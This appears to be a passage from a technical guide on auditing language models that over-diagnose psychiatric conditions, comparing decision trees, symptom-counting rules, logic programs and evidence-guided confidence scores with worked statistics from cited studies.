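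$$p = 2 \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Here $b = 16$ and $c = 4$, so $p = 0.012$. An analysis that ignored the pairing and compared 42 labels in one group of 100 with 30 in another would give about 0.08, and the auditor might wrongly dismiss the effect. The test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six changes, since five in the same direction give $p = 0.06$ and six give 0.03.

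Suppose the neutral sentence adds the label to nine of the same posts and removes it from eight. Its flip rate is 17%, almost as high as the cue's, but its net shift is only one point. The cue therefore pushes labels towards depression by about 11 points more than an irrelevant sentence does, a difference the auditor would miss by comparing only flip rates. To get an interval for that difference, the auditor can repeatedly draw posts at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each post together, and recalculate it each time. If the model answers each version several times, the auditor should first average the answers for each version of a post, because repeated runs on one post don't count as independent posts.

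Token probabilities, where available, make the comparison more sensitive. A cue that raises the probability of depression from 0.30 to 0.45 leaves a yes-or-no label unchanged, but the same increase could change the label of a post that started at 0.40. Auditors who test many cues or models should correct for the number of tests. They should also report each version's accuracy and the number of labels it produced, because the mention of a scan improved accuracy for some models while adding dozens of false labels.

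## Methods that reduce unsupported labels, and what they cost

Requiring quotations, permitting abstention or having the model compare its diagnoses in pairs reduces unsupported labels from some models, but often by making them give fewer answers or drop correct diagnoses too. Other methods give part of the decision to a fixed procedure based on the diagnostic manual. The model answers narrow questions, marks symptoms or supplies facts, and the procedure then produces or checks the diagnosis.

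### Decision trees written by experts

The American Psychiatric Association's handbook of differential diagnosis contains decision trees, which use branching questions to rule disorders in or out. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) adapted these trees for language models in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, the California study that found heavy over-diagnosis with direct questions. The team took 93 cases from the DSM-5-TR casebook, using some to refine the prompts and the rest for testing. With the direct prompt, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the most likely diagnoses. With the trees, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time, and the answers led to a diagnosis.

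| GPT-4o | Direct prompt | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| PPV | 40.4% | 65.3% |

Suppose a set of cases has 100 reference diagnoses. If these percentages are pooled rates, GPT-4o would find 77 of them with the direct prompt and add about 113 surplus ones. With the trees, it would find 71 and add about 38. The trees would remove about 13 surplus diagnoses for every correct one lost. Deleting diagnoses at random from the direct prompt's lists would remove only about 1.5 for every correct one lost, so the trees were much better than chance at removing surplus diagnoses.

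The fall in GPT-4o's sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the trees significantly reduced sensitivity in four of the study's six experiments. They significantly raised PPV in all six. Sensitivity likely fell in part because a single wrong answer can send a case down the wrong branch. If a path has seven questions and a model answers each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all seven right in about 70% of cases ($0.95^7$).

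The trees also take expert work. Dolan reports that the models at first confused substance use with medication side effects and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person having them. The researchers reworded the questions until the models interpreted them correctly, so the final wording may suit those models better than others. Sarma told Dolan to expect much worse performance with real patients, because written cases are far easier to diagnose.

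Giving a model the manual's text may not be enough. In *WiseMind*, Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o interview simulated patients with depressive, bipolar or anxiety disorders, and varied the knowledge it could use.

| Knowledge added to GPT-4o | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Example cases | 35.6% |
| Retrieved clinical text | 37.7% |
| Decision graph based on the DSM-5 | 70.7% |

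For depressive disorders, retrieved text barely changed accuracy (25.0%, against 25.6% with nothing added), while the graph raised it to 55.5%. However, the test favoured the graph, because the team generated the patients from the diagnoses at the ends of the graph's branches. Every patient therefore had a disorder that the graph could reach, whereas real patients may have a disorder it leaves out, or no disorder at all.

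Wu and colleagues' full system also split the interview between two agents, one to reason about the diagnosis and one to phrase the questions. Its accuracy was 80.2% or 85.6%, depending on the models used. The reasoning agent could mark a criterion as met, not met, in need of more detail, or contradicted by something the patient said. Accuracy dropped to 55.5% without the "more detail" option and to 49.8% without the "contradiction" option. A tree that accepts only yes or no may cause errors that a follow-up question would prevent.

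Other clinical tools, such as structured assessment scales, may help less. Lin, Rasool and colleagues (2025), in *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification*, tested whether these scales improve chatbots' diagnoses of autism, aphasia and depression. Sarma and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such scales may not work well with general models.

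### Marking criteria and counting them

A simpler method has the model mark which symptoms a text shows, and a fixed rule then turns the symptom count into a label. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, compared this method with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing and then chooses the label itself. One of the two test collections, DepSign, contains mental health forum posts that experts had labeled "not depression", "moderate" or "severe". Chen used 706 of these posts, 50 of them labeled severe.

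For the counting method, the model marked each of nine depression symptoms as present, absent or unclear, and had to quote the post for every symptom it marked present. The method labeled a post "not depression" if it had no symptoms marked present, "moderate" if it had one to four, and "severe" if it had five or more. Five is the DSM-5's minimum for a major depressive episode, but the manual has no rule for smaller counts.

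Chen measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises an error by the square of its distance from the right label. Confusing "not depression" with "severe" therefore carries four times the penalty of confusing "moderate" with "severe".

| Model and method | Weighted kappa | Severe posts missed, of 50 | Non-depressed posts labeled depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, chain-of-thought | 0.112 | 10 | 87% |
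| Qwen3.5-9B, counting | 0.255 | 47 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, chain-of-thought | 0.228 | 16 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, counting | 0.207 | 42 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, chain-of-thought | 0.220 | 19 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, counting | 0.207 | 42 | 76% |

The counting rule more than doubled the small Qwen model's kappa, but the model went from missing 10 severe posts to missing 47. With chain-of-thought, it had labeled 526 posts severe, 40 of them correctly; with the counting rule, it labeled 38 severe, three of them correctly. About 8% of the "severe" labels were right with either method, so the rule produced far fewer of these labels but did not make them more trustworthy. It removed about 12 false "severe" labels for each true one it lost, the same ratio as deleting labels at random. Chen similarly found that the two methods no longer differed significantly after he recalibrated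 the chain-of-thought labels on 600 labeled posts.

For the two larger models, counting symptoms did not improve kappa and increased the number of non-depressed people labeled as depressed. Under the counting rule, a single symptom makes a post "moderate", so one mention of bad sleep is enough.

Counting symptoms misses severe cases mainly because posts are short and people don't list their symptoms. The models marked an average of about two symptoms per post as present, well below the five the rule requires. They marked almost none of the others "absent", so nearly all the uncounted symptoms were ones the post left unclear, which the rule treats as absent. The count also ignores intensity, so a post solely about a detailed suicide plan would show one symptom and count as "moderate".

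Chen tested whether the loss came from reasoning about symptoms separately or from counting them. When the models wrote a line on each of the nine symptoms and then chose a label themselves, they missed 13 to 19 of the 50 severe posts. The counting rule, applied to the same lines, missed 37 to 44, so the loss came from the counting. Using a 21-item questionnaire and keeping the threshold at five reduced the larger models' misses to 30 and 26, still well above the 16 and 19 with chain-of-thought.

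In return, counting gives the auditor labels that are easier to check and more stable. Between identical runs on Chen's other collection, 105 and 132 of the two larger models' 706 labels changed with chain-of-thought, compared with 21 and 29 with counting. At least 97.7% of those models' quotations appeared word for word in the posts. For Qwen, the share was 92.4% on one collection and 80.9% on the other, so its quotations need checking before anyone relies on the count.

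### Rules in a logic program

A symptom count covers only part of a disorder's definition. A logic program can cover all of it, including duration and exclusions. To build one, a language model reads a diagnostic manual, such as the eleventh revision of the ICD, and drafts its requirements as formal rules. An expert compares the draft with the manual and corrects it. A solver, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then applies the finished rules to the facts about a patient. The DSM's rule for a major depressive episode might look like this:

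$$\text{episode} \leftarrow (n \geq 5) \wedge (\text{low mood} \vee \text{lost interest}) \wedge (\text{days} \geq 14) \wedge \text{distress or impairment} \wedge \neg\,\text{other cause}$$

Here $n$ is the number of symptoms present in the same two weeks, and $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". A working solver never miscounts or skips a requirement, and it always gives the same answer for the same facts. It can also list the facts it used to reach a diagnosis, so an auditor can delete one and check whether the diagnosis still follows.

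The expert's review is essential because a mistake in a rule affects every patient. If the draft had "more than five" instead of "at least five", the program would reject everyone with exactly five symptoms. Reviewing the whole manual would also be a large job. The expert-built rules in *MentalBench* cover 23 disorders, while Wu and colleagues report more than 150 overlapping conditions in the DSM-5 and ICD-11.

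The solver guarantees only that the diagnosis follows from the facts it receives. If a language model reads "my mother can't get out of bed" and records fatigue for the writer, the solver will count the writer as fatigued. Missing facts can also cause errors. Many logic programs treat a statement as false if they can't prove it, so "no other cause" would hold for a patient whose drug use never came up. A safer program would require that someone had asked about drug use before ruling it out.

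A diagnosis can also satisfy its criteria and still be wrong because the model overlooked evidence against it. In a simulated interview from *DIPSY*, Qwen3 235B wrongly diagnosed major depressive disorder because it failed to account for contradicting evidence. It still got a perfect score on the benchmark's check that it had gathered enough evidence for its own diagnosis. A solver given only the supporting facts would have reached the same wrong diagnosis.

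### Evidence-guided reasoning and its confidence score

*Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo and colleagues, 2025) has the model do the reasoning itself, but in a fixed order. The model extracts the patient's symptoms from a dialogue with a clinician and matches them to three candidate disorders in a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "major depressive disorder has symptom depressed mood". It then checks each disorder's criteria and exclusions before giving a diagnosis. The paper compares this method with a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, both of which also included the DSM-5 criteria.

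| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Accuracy, evidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| MedLlama | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The method raised accuracy over the better of the other two prompts by 30 percentage points for OpenBioLLM, nine for Gemini, eight for DeepSeek and two for Claude, and lowered it by one for MedLlama. The effect on surplus diagnoses was smaller. Precision was at most eight percentage points higher than with the direct prompt, and for three of the five models it was lower than with chain-of-thought.

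These figures measure agreement with another language model. Experts had annotated the 1,339 dialogues for symptoms, severity and suicide risk, but not for diagnosis, so Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini apply the DSM-5 criteria to the symptom annotations. Part of the gain may come from the prompt's resemblance to this procedure, since the prompt also takes a model through the criteria step by step. They also tested three of the models on 235 dialogues with established reference labels, where the method raised Claude's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.69 and Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.75. But those patients had conditions such as asthma and pneumonia, so the results provide little evidence about psychiatric labels.

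The second part of the method scores how far to trust each diagnosis. A language model splits the rationale into claims, and each claim $i$ gets a value $c_i$ of 2 if the knowledge graph supports it, 1 if it goes beyond the graph, 0 if it has no connection to it and −1 if it contradicts it. The program multiplies this value by $m_i$, a measure of how closely the claim matches the graph, and turns the sum into a knowledge attribution score between 0 and 1:

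$$\text{KAS} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i c_i m_i}}$$

A logic consistency score (LCS) from 0 to 3 rates whether the reasoning follows the manual's rules. The final confidence score is

$$0.75 \times \text{KAS} + 0.25 \times \frac{\text{LCS}}{3}$$

This formula scores flawed diagnoses too high. Suppose a rationale makes five claims, each with a match of 0.8, and the graph supports three and contradicts two. The sum is 3.2, which gives a KAS of 0.96. Even if the diagnosis breaks the manual's logic and gets an LCS of 0, the final score is 0.72. Yuan and colleagues report a lower score, 0.291, for a depression diagnosis with four symptoms and no core symptom, but that figure corresponds to equal weights for the two parts. With the weights they chose, it would be 0.44.

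The score also can't be read as the probability that a label is correct. With evidence-guided prompting, DeepSeek's average score was 0.56 but its accuracy was 0.29, while Gemini's average score was 0.77 and its accuracy was 0.88.

The biggest problem for an audit of unsupported labels is that the score compares the claims with the manual but not with the patient's words. Worthlessness is a symptom of depression in the DSM, so a rationale that cites it can score well even if the patient never mentioned it. An auditor would have to add a separate check against the transcript.

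### The invented post under a decision rule

For the invented post about the house move, the chatbot cited only four symptoms, so the rule for a major depressive episode, which requires at least five, would reject its label. If the chatbot had misread a few more details as symptoms, the rule would have accepted the label.

| Facts given to the rule | Symptoms | Core symptom | Impairment | Episode? |
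|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's four claims | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Also low mood, read into the month in college | 5 | Yes | No, "work is fine" | No |
| Also impairment, read into the mother's mornings | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only what the post supports | 1 | No | No | No |

The rule blocks a label if the model's claims leave a requirement unmet. It accepts a label based on invented symptoms, other people's symptoms or past symptoms, provided there are enough of them. A model that makes more of these mistakes is therefore more likely to have its label accepted. Chen's counting rule would do worse on this post, because it would label the writer moderately depressed based on the insomnia alone, even if the model had read everything correctly.

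The "no" in the bottom row is also too strong, because the post doesn't mention appetite, concentration or several other symptoms. A better rule would separate unknown symptoms from absent ones. If $m$ symptoms are present and $u$ are unknown, the five-symptom requirement is met when $m \geq 5$ and ruled out when $m + u < 5$. Otherwise it remains open, and the model should ask a question or abstain. In this post, one symptom is present and eight are unknown, so the requirement remains open.

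This rule would leave many more cases without an answer. In Chen's test on the forum posts, Qwen marked five or more symptoms as present in only 38 of the 706 posts and almost never marked a symptom absent, so the rule would have settled the requirement for only about 5% of the posts. That may be the right result for short posts, but a clinic that expected a label for everyone would need people to handle the rest.

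### Retesting after a change

The auditor should run the old and new systems on the same cases, and nobody should use those cases to refine prompts or choose thresholds. If the team rewords a question because of a mistake on a test case, that case is no longer a fair test and needs replacing. If each case gets one label, the auditor can compare the systems with the McNemar test from the cue experiments, as Wu and colleagues did. If each case gets a list of diagnoses, the auditor can repeatedly resample whole cases and recalculate the difference between the systems.

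The two systems being compared should also have access to the same labels. On the second of Chen's collections, counting scored higher than chain-of-thought for all three models when Chen used 600 labeled posts to choose its thresholds, but lower for all three when the thresholds were fixed in advance, so the gain came from the labels. The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. On the forum posts, Qwen's kappa was 0.143 higher with counting than with chain-of-thought, but only 0.093 higher than with simply asking for the label.

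A retest should report surplus and missed diagnoses separately, because a combined score can improve while one of them gets much worse, as Qwen's kappa did. Whether a change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If missing a disorder is five times as harmful as adding one, a change is worthwhile only if it removes more than five surplus diagnoses for each correct one it loses. The decision trees met this standard for GPT-4o, removing about 13 surplus diagnoses for each correct one lost. Averages can hide who is harmed, though, so the auditor should count missed severe cases separately. The test cases should also include people with no disorder and texts with too little information. The auditor should report the share of cases answered alongside these figures, because a system can raise its PPV by skipping the hard cases.

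Each new model version should be tested again, even if nothing else has changed. In their later study, Sarma and colleagues found that o3-pro had a PPV of 76% with a plain prompt, higher than GPT-4o's 65.3% with the trees. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and different selections of cases from the casebook. The tree study did not include reasoning models. The trees suppressed many surplus diagnoses from GPT-4o, but with a model that gives fewer surplus diagnoses, they might remove mostly correct ones. Running o3-pro on the same cases with and without the trees would test this.

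Auditors need the exact version name, such as the "o3-pro-2025-06-10" that Sarma and colleagues published, to know when to retest a model. A chat app may not show the version name or let users keep an old version. Auditors of such apps should rerun a fixed set of cases at regular intervals and treat a sudden shift in the labels as a sign that the model has changed.
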